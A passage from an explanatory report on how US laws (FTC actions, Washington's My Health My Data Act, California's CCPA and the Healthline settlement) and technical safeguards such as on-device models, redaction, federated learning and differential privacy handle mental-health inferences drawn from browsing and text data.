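The FTC covers part of the gap. It has no general privacy law to enforce, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken promises about data. Its case most relevant to this report is the one it brought in 2023 against BetterHelp, an online counselling company. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp promised users privacy, then shared their email addresses and sign-up questionnaire answers with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. At one point, BetterHelp allegedly used information about who had previously been in therapy to have Facebook find similar people. The company agreed to pay $7.8 million in refunds and to stop sharing health data for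 advertising.

In that case the users had supplied the health information themselves. The FTC went further in its 2024 case against Gravy Analytics, a location-data company, charging that it was unfair in itself to sell sensitive inferences drawn from people's movements, including inferences about their health. The same argument would apply to a company that sold inferences about mood drawn from browsing. But Gravy Analytics settled, as Avast and BetterHelp did, so no court has ruled on the argument.

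The FTC also requires some health apps to tell users when the apps disclose their health data without permission. The rule covers apps that can draw health information from several sources and manage it for the user, so a mood app that combines a questionnaire with data from a watch might well qualify. The rule doesn't cover the discount-code extension, because people don't use it to manage their health.

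The main weakness of this system is that it works case by case and after the event. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and a company that never promised privacy is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC's commissioners also change with administrations, and a later commission may not share Khan's view that browsing data is intrinsically sensitive.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

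Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health information that HIPAA does not cover, and its main provisions took effect in March 2024. The Act defines consumer health data as information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health status. The definition expressly includes health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by algorithm or machine learning, and the Act counts inferring data as a form of collecting it.

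Washington's My Health My Data Act comes closer than any of the other laws to naming passive inference. Guidance from the state's attorney general gives the example of a retailer that assigned customers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on what they bought. The score is consumer health data even though the shopping list is not. By the same logic, a month of visit times is not consumer health data, but the label "probably depressed" inferred from it is.

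The Act lets a company collect consumer health data only if the person consents to a specified purpose, or if the company needs the data to provide something the person asked for. Sharing the data for another purpose requires separate consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. To sell the data, the company needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. People can also ask for a list of everyone who received their data, and have the data deleted. The Act applies to businesses of any size and to non-profit organisations.

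People can sue under the state's consumer protection law, a right that no general US privacy statute had provided on such a scale for this kind of data. They must, however, show an injury to their business or property. Someone who paid for an app or lost a job might be able to show this, but distress alone does not qualify, even though it is the most likely result of finding out about such a label.

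In February 2025 a user of several phone apps sued Amazon in what lawyers widely described as the first suit under the Act. The user alleged that Amazon collected location data through software inside other companies' apps, and argued that someone's movements can reveal visits to health services. The case tests how far location counts as health data, so it will not settle how the Act treats a score from a model.

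The Act has two large exclusions. It does not protect people acting as employees, so it would not cover a Washington employer who estimated staff moods from their work laptops. It also does not apply to government agencies or to contractors handling data for them, so the public schools in Vancouver and their supplier, Gaggle, are almost certainly outside it, even though students, like employees, are among the people least able to refuse monitoring.

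The Act also excludes information that a company reasonably believes someone has made available to the general public. A company that scored public posts could rely on this exclusion for the posts, but it is unclear whether the exclusion would also cover the score, because the person who wrote the posts never published the score.

### Healthline and California law

California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers personal information in general, including any inference that a company uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour or psychological trends. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose such inferences to people who ask for their data, even when the inferences come from public sources. The act classifies health information that a company collects and analyses as "sensitive", and people can tell the company to limit how it uses this information.

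The largest test so far of how the CCPA treats data about what people read is the case of Healthline, a San Francisco publisher of health articles. Healthline earned money from advertisements and let advertising companies collect data about its readers. On 1 July 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a settlement in which Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million, then the largest penalty under the CCPA.

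Bonta made four main allegations. The first was that opting out did not work. Under the CCPA, people can refuse to have their data sold or shared for targeted advertising, but Bonta alleged that Healthline still sent advertisers the data of readers who had opted out through its form or a browser signal. The second was that Healthline's cookie banner was deceptive because it appeared to turn off advertising cookies but didn't. The third was that Healthline's contracts with advertising companies lacked the privacy terms the CCPA requires, and that Healthline had assumed without checking that some of those companies had signed an industry agreement.

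The fourth allegation was that Healthline had shared the titles of the articles people were reading, along with data that could identify their browsers. Some titles were aimed at people newly diagnosed with a serious illness such as HIV. Bonta argued that this sharing broke the purpose limitation rule, because a reader looking for advice after a diagnosis would not expect the publisher to pass the title on to advertisers, and a vague reference to advertising in a privacy policy does not change that. It was the first time the state had enforced this rule.

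The settlement bars Healthline from sharing article titles that suggest a reader has already been diagnosed. It also requires Healthline to make its opt-outs work and check its contracts. Because Healthline settled, no court ruled on whether a title is health information.

The ban on sharing titles is useful but narrow. It would cover "Newly diagnosed with depression: what next?", but it might not cover "Am I depressed or just exhausted?", the page the invented woman opened at 02:16. The settlement gives less protection to people who only wonder whether they have an illness than to people who know they do, and with depression the first group is large. The order binds only Healthline, though other publishers have probably read it.

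A second California law, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, mostly concerns doctors, but since 2023 it has also covered apps and websites that market themselves as helping people get mental health services. Such a service generally needs a user's authorisation before disclosing information about their "inferred or diagnosed" mental health disorder. People can sue over negligent disclosure without proving that they lost money.

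### One app under three laws

Suppose a company offers a free app that reads the titles of the pages people open and recommends similar articles. Once a week it also runs the titles through a language model, which labels some users "probably depressed", and the company sells a list of the labelled accounts to an advertising firm. The company's privacy policy mentions only "improving advertising". The woman on night shifts uses the app, and her titles include "Am I depressed or just exhausted?" and "Sertraline while breastfeeding?"

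| | European Union | Washington | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the page titles protected as health data? | Yes, for titles like these | Arguable until the company uses them to estimate health | Once the company analyses them for health |
| Is the label protected? | Yes, even if it is wrong | Yes, the Act names inferred data | Yes, as a sensitive inference |
| What does the company need before making the label? | Explicit consent and a written risk assessment | Consent for that purpose | Notice, and a way for users to limit it |
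| What does it need before selling the label? | Explicit consent to the sale | Signed authorisation naming the buyer | A working opt-out |
| Who can take the company to court? | Regulators and the woman | The attorney general and, if she has lost money or property, the woman | The attorney general; the woman only after a data breach |

The company breaches EU law at almost every step. It also lacks the consent that the ePrivacy Directive requires, since reading titles to estimate mood isn't necessary for recommending articles. The woman can claim compensation for distress, however minor, but she must prove she suffered some harm. The CJEU established this in 2023 in a case about Austria's postal service. The service had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, and one man was upset to learn which party it had matched him with.

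In Washington the company breaks the law when it makes the label without asking, and again when it sells the label. It would have a better defence if it sold only the raw titles and left the buyer to make the estimate, as Jumpshot's customers could have done. It could then argue that a reading list does not identify anyone's health status. That argument is weak for titles about sertraline but might succeed for a log of visit times.

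In California, a company that estimates moods openly to help its users faces stricter rules than one that does it quietly to sell advertising. The CCPA covers only businesses that are above a certain size, trade in the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. A small company that made the estimate for its own use could be exempt. This one probably isn't, because it makes its money selling data, but it only has to offer a working opt-out, and the woman doesn't know there is anything to opt out of. Had the company called its product a mood coach and offered to connect users with therapists, the stricter medical-information law would have applied.

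All three laws rely on someone finding out. The woman can ask the company for her data in any of these places, and in Washington she can also ask who received it. But she has no reason to suspect an article recommender, and the buyers have no reason to tell her. The few known cases came to light because regulators tested a site, journalists investigated, or a company's own documents became public.

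She would have less protection in most other American states than in any of the three. Several states have passed privacy laws that require consent for sensitive data, but some, such as Virginia's, cover health information only if it reveals a "diagnosis". A program's guess that someone is depressed, like the company's label, is not a diagnosis, so people should not rely on it, and laws like Virginia's may not cover it.

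## On-device processing and other technical safeguards

Legal rights are of little use to people who never learn that a company has labelled them. Technical safeguards can protect them by limiting what data leaves a device or what a recipient can learn from that data. But engineers designed most of these safeguards to keep raw records secret, and a recipient can often still obtain a mental-health estimate.

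### Menta, a classifier that runs on a phone

On-device processing means running the analysis on the user's own phone or computer, so the raw records don't have to go to a server. This is difficult with language models because they need a lot of memory. *Menta* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that infers people's mental health from social-media posts and runs entirely on an iPhone 15 Pro Max.

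Menta has 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers built it by further training Alibaba's open model Qwen-3 on Reddit posts labelled for stress, depression or suicide risk. They reduced the file to 2.33 GB by storing the parameters less precisely, mostly in about four bits each. Menta uses about 3 GB of the phone's 8 GB of memory while running.

The researchers compared its accuracy on six tasks with published results for two larger models, Mental-Alpaca and Mental-FLAN-T5. The last column, calculated from the mix of labels in each dataset, shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

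| Task | Menta | Mental-Alpaca | Mental-FLAN-T5 | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, yes or no | 82% | 82% | 80% | 52% |
| Depression, yes or no | 80% | 78% | 76% | 73% |
| Depression, four levels | 75% | 75% | 76% | 73% |
| Suicidal thoughts, yes or no | 60% | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Suicide risk, yes or no | 51% | 73% | 87% | 78% |
| Suicide risk, five levels | 35% | 40% | 48% | 34% |

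Menta matches the larger models on stress and depression, so a company could not easily claim to need a server for those tasks. It is much worse on suicide risk, and labeling everyone at risk would be right far more often than Menta is on the yes-or-no version of that task.

The 75% accuracy for four levels of depression is also only slightly better than labeling every post "minimal", which would be right for 73% of them. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each level, is 38%, compared with 25% for guessing. For depression as a yes-or-no question, balanced accuracy is 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

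Menta is certainly smaller than its two rivals, but it is unclear by how much. The paper lists both rivals at 13 billion parameters in its tables, but at 7 billion and 11 billion in its text.

Menta took about 5 to 28 seconds per item on the phone, and about 11 seconds per post for the yes-or-no question about depression. The paper calls this real-time, which is fair for one post, but checking 300 posts a day would take the phone nearly an hour. The researchers timed it on stored Reddit posts, not on a live feed. Models with around 1 billion parameters mostly gave near-random answers or failed to answer in the required format. Owners of cheaper phones with too little memory for larger models may therefore get a version that uploads their posts.

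Keeping the analysis on the phone does not make it more accurate. In one test, Menta labelled a Reddit thread as suicidal behaviour when the right label was "supportive". Several users in the thread were comforting somebody in distress, and the text contained the placeholder "Hyperactive behavior" several times. Chiu's classifier made a similar mistake with people who wrote kindly about other people's depression.

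When the user browses social media, the proposed software collects posts, runs the model on the phone and saves what the paper's diagram calls a "meta log". The paper also describes the design as working "without storing personal data", which conflicts with the diagram if the log contains the model's labels and their dates.

Menta's prompts also concern the person who wrote the post, so an app that ran them on a user's feed would label the user's friends rather than the user.

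### Four designs of one app

An app that estimates from browsing whether its user is in low mood could upload every browsing record and calculate a mood score on a server. It could instead upload only daily totals, such as 12 minutes on health sites and 48 minutes online after midnight. It could also calculate the score on the phone and either upload only the score or keep that on the phone too.

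| Design | The company learns | A hacker who copies the company's database learns | A court order to the company reveals | Someone holding the unlocked phone learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload everything | Every page, search and time, and the score | The same, for every user | The same, for the person named | The browser's history and whatever the app shows |
| Upload daily category totals | When she is online, how long she spends on each kind of site, and probably the score | The same, for every user | The same, for the person named | The browser's history and whatever the app shows |
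| Upload only the score | "Probably depressed", with dates | A ready-made list of people in low mood | The label and its dates | The browser's history and whatever the app shows |
| Keep the score on the phone | That she uses a mood app | A list of the app's users | That she has an account | The browser's history and any saved scores |

Uploading only daily totals hides the most specific details, such as the woman's search for sertraline, but the company could still later run a new model on the old totals.

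Uploading only the score sends the least data of the three designs that upload anything, but it may expose her most directly, because a thief would not have to interpret anything. It also makes a wrong label harder to correct, because the company does not have the records that could show she was working nights.

Keeping a user's mental-health score on her phone is the only design that leaves the company with almost nothing to sell, lose or hand over. Her account still shows that she uses a mood app, which suggests something about her mental health. A court may also be able to order a search of the phone.

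The last column is nearly the same for every design because a partner who knows the user's passcode can read the browser history in any case. Keeping scores on the phone can increase the risk if the app saves a year of them. For someone whose main worry is the person they live with, an app that deletes each score after using it is safer than one that only avoids uploading it.

### How a local score can still get out

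An app may run its analysis on the phone, as its maker promises, and still expose the resulting mental health score. The phone's backup may copy the app's files to a cloud service, and syncing may send the score to a tablet that the whole family uses. A notification such as "You seem low this week" may appear on a locked screen, where a colleague can read it.

The app's own network traffic can also reveal the score. If the phone downloads an article about depression only when the score is high, the server's log shows which phones have high scores, even though the server never receives the score itself. A crash report or usage statistic reveals the same thing if it records that the app offered the questionnaire. The maker can avoid this by sending every article to every phone in advance and leaving such events out of its statistics. It can also exclude the score from backups and use neutral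 wording in notifications.

Users mostly have to trust that an app's maker keeps the analysis on the device. Researchers can check by recording the app's traffic, as Vekaria and colleagues did with AI assistants, but the next update may behave differently. Even when the analysis is local, EU law can require consent just to read records on a device.

### Making the records coarser

Coarsening replaces exact values with broader ones, such as a full web address with the category "health". Replacing addresses with domains is not enough, since four domains singled out most people in the German study of browsing habits.

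Lien, Bai and Chen (2019), in *Visited Websites May Reveal Users' Demographic Information and Personality*, tested a much stronger version. They used a Chrome extension to collect 12.8 million page visits from 672 people, and sorted more than 4 million different addresses into 88 categories, an average of over 40,000 per category. Facebook, Google search, Gmail and YouTube were kept as separate categories because they received so many visits. For each person, they calculated the share of visits in each category and how often the person was online in each hour of the day.

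From these numbers, the best model got people's gender right about 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the baseline. It did much worse on age bracket (46%, compared with 41% for the baseline) and relationship status (51%, compared with 48%).

Predictions of personality were even weaker. Scores for each of six traits ran from 0 to 50, and the typical error was a little over five points. Grouping similar users before prediction cut the error by about half a point or less. The researchers suspected that, without this step, some of their models did little better than giving everybody the average score. The abstract's claim that simple algorithms can "easily predict" personality is too strong, but the gender result does show that even severely coarsened data still contains information.

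Lien and colleagues did not try to predict mental health, but other evidence suggests that coarsening browsing data would do little to prevent such predictions. The German study of depression and browsing used only eight categories of site, and its best-supported signal was the share of phone use after midnight, which hiding the addresses doesn't affect. A company could also blur the times, but that would remove information its mood estimate needs.

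Coarsening is still worth doing because it removes details the estimate doesn't need, such as a drug's name. The researchers also recommend adding random noise.

### Removing what people say about themselves

Redaction deletes names, addresses and other identifying details from text. Companies often redact chat logs before sharing them with researchers or publishing them.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested whether removing personal disclosures protects privacy, using complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Llama 3.3, a language model, removed messages in which users stated things like their age, gender, religion or family role, then tried to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest.

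| | Llama's F1 score | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

For at least half of the people whose country or gender the model got right, it reached the correct answer within the first 5% of their messages and didn't change it afterwards.

The result for country probably overstates how much redacted text reveals, because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, which narrows down the country without subtle reasoning. The paper is also inconsistent about place names. Its introduction describes removing them, but its methods section describes using that step only to measure what users had disclosed, so some place names may have remained in the text.

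Many of the model's guesses relied on stereotypes. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. So even after redaction, people who fit the stereotypes are exposed, and people who don't may get a false label that they can't see.

The logs contained plenty of material relevant to mental health, although the study did not try to infer it. Before any filtering, about 35% of the 1.24 million messages included personal information. About 50,000 messages concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood, and about 6,000 more concerned mental health. The filter targeted demographic statements, so a message about feeling hopeless could pass through.

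Redaction works especially poorly for conversations about distress. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) built 240 artificial profiles from a US health survey. They had one language model play the person, with instructions to keep personal details private by default, and another play a chatbot offering support. They then used a separate model to try to reconstruct the profile from the conversation.

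It could recover between 33% and 41% of the 21 facts in each profile, and its first guess about these was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. The people were simulated, and real people may reveal more or less. But the finding is unsurprising, since someone who asks for help with low mood has to mention it. Deleting the person's name would leave that information in the text, and deleting the information as well would make the text useless.

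Stronger privacy protection usually makes text less useful. When Goswami and colleagues tested measures such as masking names, altering text and adding noise, models' F1 scores on social-media tasks fell by 1% to 23%.

### Training a model without collecting the data

Menta can analyse posts on a phone because researchers had already trained it on public Reddit posts. A company that wants to train a model on private records would normally have to collect them, but federated learning avoids this by sending the model to where the records are stored.

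A server sends a copy of the current model to each participant, such as a phone. The phone trains its copy on its own records for a while and returns only the changes, called an update. The server combines everyone's models and sends out the result, and the cycle repeats. In the usual method, the combined model is an average in which participants with more records count for more:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

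Here wₖ is participant *k*'s version of the model's parameters, nₖ is how many records that participant has, and n is the total number of records.

A participant in federated learning can be a whole country instead of a single phone. In *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026) trained a model to infer mood from the sensor readings and app use of 167 students in six countries, with each country as one participant. This arrangement would keep data from crossing borders, but every student's records would still leave the phone and be stored with other students' records in a national database.

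Kalpande and colleagues' federated model reached an AUC of 0.744, better than the versions they trained on pooled data. That suggests federated learning need not reduce accuracy, though in an earlier study it did 10% to 15% worse than pooled training. Kalpande and colleagues let each country keep a partly separate model, which probably helped.

#### What an update can reveal

An update can give away the records behind it. Suppose a very simple model predicts a questionnaire score from one number, the minutes someone spends online after midnight:

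score = w × minutes + b

The phone calculates the error between the predicted score and the person's real score. In standard training, the change to the weight w is proportional to the error times the minutes the person was online after midnight, and the change to the bias b is proportional to the error alone. If the phone sends back changes of 96 and 2, the server can divide 96 by 2 to calculate that the person was online for 48 minutes after midnight, even though it never received that number.

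Real updates are harder to decode because they usually mix several records together, but a language model's millions or billions of parameters give an attacker more numbers to work from. This attack, called gradient inversion, first worked well on images. For text, *SOMP* (2026) describes an earlier method that can reconstruct whole batches exactly, and presents a new one that works better on long passages and larger batches.

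In many of these attacks, the server is the attacker. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), the attacker is another participant, who follows the rules but analyses the combined updates to recover other people's text. Letting participants see only the combined result therefore isn't a complete defence. *TIGER* (2026) warns that an attack's failure in some settings may make federated learning look safer than it is. Researchers carried out these attacks, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens in practice.

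Federated learning protects people only while the model is being trained. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) points out that companies typically put the finished model on a server, so patients have to send it their data each time they use it. Running the finished model on patients' own devices would avoid this. But federated training still gives the company a better model for estimating people's mental health, which it can use on people who never took part.

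### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about any one person by adding calibrated random noise. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. At ε = 1, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 0, the result can't depend on anyone's data, so it is useless. A common looser version also allows a small probability, δ (delta), that the limit fails.

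#### Yes-or-no reports with random errors

Randomised response is the easiest form to follow. Each phone holds a true flag, "yes" or "no", for whether its user is depressed. Before reporting it, the phone makes a random choice between telling the truth and giving the opposite answer. It tells the truth with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is 73% at ε = 1. The other 27% of the time it reports the wrong answer, and the company can't tell which reports are wrong.

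Suppose 10,000 people use the app and the true answer for 570 of them (5.7%) is "yes". About 417 of these people report "yes", as do about 2,536 of the 9,430 people whose true answer is "no". The company receives about 2,953 "yes" reports, or 29.5% of the total.

That figure is much too high, but the company knows how often phones lie and can correct for it. If everyone's true flag were "no", 26.9% of reports would still be "yes", and if everyone's were "yes", 73.1% would be. The estimate is therefore

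(29.5 − 26.9) / (73.1 − 26.9) = 5.7%

using unrounded numbers. Chance would move the estimate by about one percentage point, so the company could usually expect to get something between 3.8% and 7.6%. With a million users the range would narrow to between 5.5% and 5.9%.

A single report reveals much less. If a phone reports "yes", the chance that its user's true flag is "yes" rises from 5.7% to 14%. The user can still plausibly deny having a "yes" flag, because about six in seven users whose phones report "yes" have a true flag of "no".

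Because of the noise, the method is good for population statistics but bad for alerts. A public health agency could use the reports to see whether depression is rising in a region. But if a helpline phoned everybody who reported "yes", it would call 2,536 people whose true answer is "no" and miss 153 whose true answer is "yes". Reducing the noise would make the calls more accurate but reveal more about each person. An app meant to help individuals should therefore use the true flag on the phone and add noise only to the data it sends out.

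The noise doesn't correct mistakes in the flag either. If the phones used the illustrative model from the worked example on social-media posts, 23% of users would have a "yes" flag. Randomised response would recover that 23%, even though only 5.7% of users are actually depressed.

Repeated reports also weaken the protection. If the phone made a fresh random choice each week, then over 20 weeks someone whose true answer was always "yes" would report "yes" about 15 times, and someone whose true answer was always "no" would report it about 5 times, so the company could easily tell them apart. A phone can avoid this by choosing its answer once and repeating it for as long as the true flag stays the same, although a change in the answer may then reveal that the flag has changed.

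If people trust the company with their true flags, it can add noise to the total instead. At ε = 1, standard noise typically shifts a count by one or two people, so the company could publish a figure very close to 570. Randomised response is typically off by about 100 people. But the more accurate method requires a central list of who is depressed, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

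#### Adding noise to model updates

Noise can also make federated updates harder to decode. Sarwar and Roy Dipta (2025), in *FedMentor*, adapted small language models to mental-health text this way. Each participant added noise before sending its update, with a typical size of

σ / ε

where σ depends on the part of the model. The researchers used ε = 0.5 for posts about feeling like a burden or not belonging, which they considered most sensitive, and 1.5 and 2.0 for two other datasets. Posts in the most sensitive group therefore got four times as much noise as those at 2.0.

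Federated models trained with and without the noise scored almost the same. Both scored well below models trained on pooled data on one measure, the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. For the smallest model on posts about stress, with examples in the prompt, the overlap was about 3% for both federated versions and 13% for the pooled one. The paper describes the federated results as close to those from pooled data, but that is true of only some of its measures.

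The true privacy protection may be weaker than the stated ε implies. The standard proof requires capping the size of each update before adding noise, but the published algorithm has no such step. It also reduces the noise when the model's quality drops. In addition, each participant was a whole dataset rather than one person's phone.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) compared training without noise to training at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 7, where a lower ε means more noise. With more noise, attackers trying to tell whether a text was in the training data came closer to guessing at random, and the models' performance did not drop significantly.

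Differential privacy guarantees very little at larger values of ε. With randomised response at ε = 7, a phone would report the true answer 99.9% of the time. Large models often leak much less than the mathematical limit allows, so training at ε = 7 may still help. If a company advertises "differential privacy" without giving its ε, users learn almost nothing about how well it protects them.

### Which harms the technical proposals address

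The estimate itself gets little attention in this research. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviews 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 that proposed technical fixes for privacy problems in emotion AI, software that infers people's emotions. Many of the systems analysed faces, voices or body signals instead of browsing records, but the safeguards were mostly the ones described here.

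| What the papers did | Papers, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Described the input data, such as faces or voices, as sensitive | 39 |
| Tried to reduce the risk of exposing the input data | 33 |
| Raised the risk that input data could reveal other sensitive facts, mostly identity or demographics | 26 |
| Reflected on the nature of the emotion estimate itself | 6 |
| Raised surveillance as a concern | 4 |
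| Tried to stop software from inferring emotions | 2 |

Of the 33 papers about exposure, 19 used federated learning. Another common approach altered the data so that software could no longer infer a person's age, gender or identity but could still infer their emotion. For a mood app, that would be like hiding a user's name and age but keeping the label "probably depressed".

Chowdhary and colleagues argue that much of the field confuses privacy with security. About a third of the papers they reviewed assumed that people's privacy was safe as long as nobody stole the data. Thirteen treated privacy partly as an obstacle, because it limits how much data researchers can collect. Only one included a study with users.

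Securing the inputs is still worthwhile. If Avast had kept its users' browsing records on their computers, Jumpshot would have had none of that data to sell. A paper about one safeguard can't be expected to solve every problem, and the reviewers agree that such methods can be part of a wider plan. Their criticism applies most strongly to companies that present one of these methods as proof that their emotion software respects privacy.

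The two papers on preventing inference describe ways to alter the input. One method adds noise to speech so that software cannot recognise the speaker's emotion, and the other alters images of faces to hide brief, involuntary expressions. For browsing, the nearest equivalent might be software that opens decoy pages at random hours. That could hide the woman's sleeping pattern, but her search for sertraline would still be in the log. The software in another paper in the review estimated how engaged a whole class was instead of scoring each pupil, so there was no individual score to leak.

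None of these safeguards determines who should receive an estimate. Encryption can keep a student's alert from hackers, and federated learning can keep essays off a supplier's server during training. Neither protects the student if the software, working as intended, alerts the wrong adult at school. The reviewers suggest that developers talk to the people their software will analyse and consider not building some systems.
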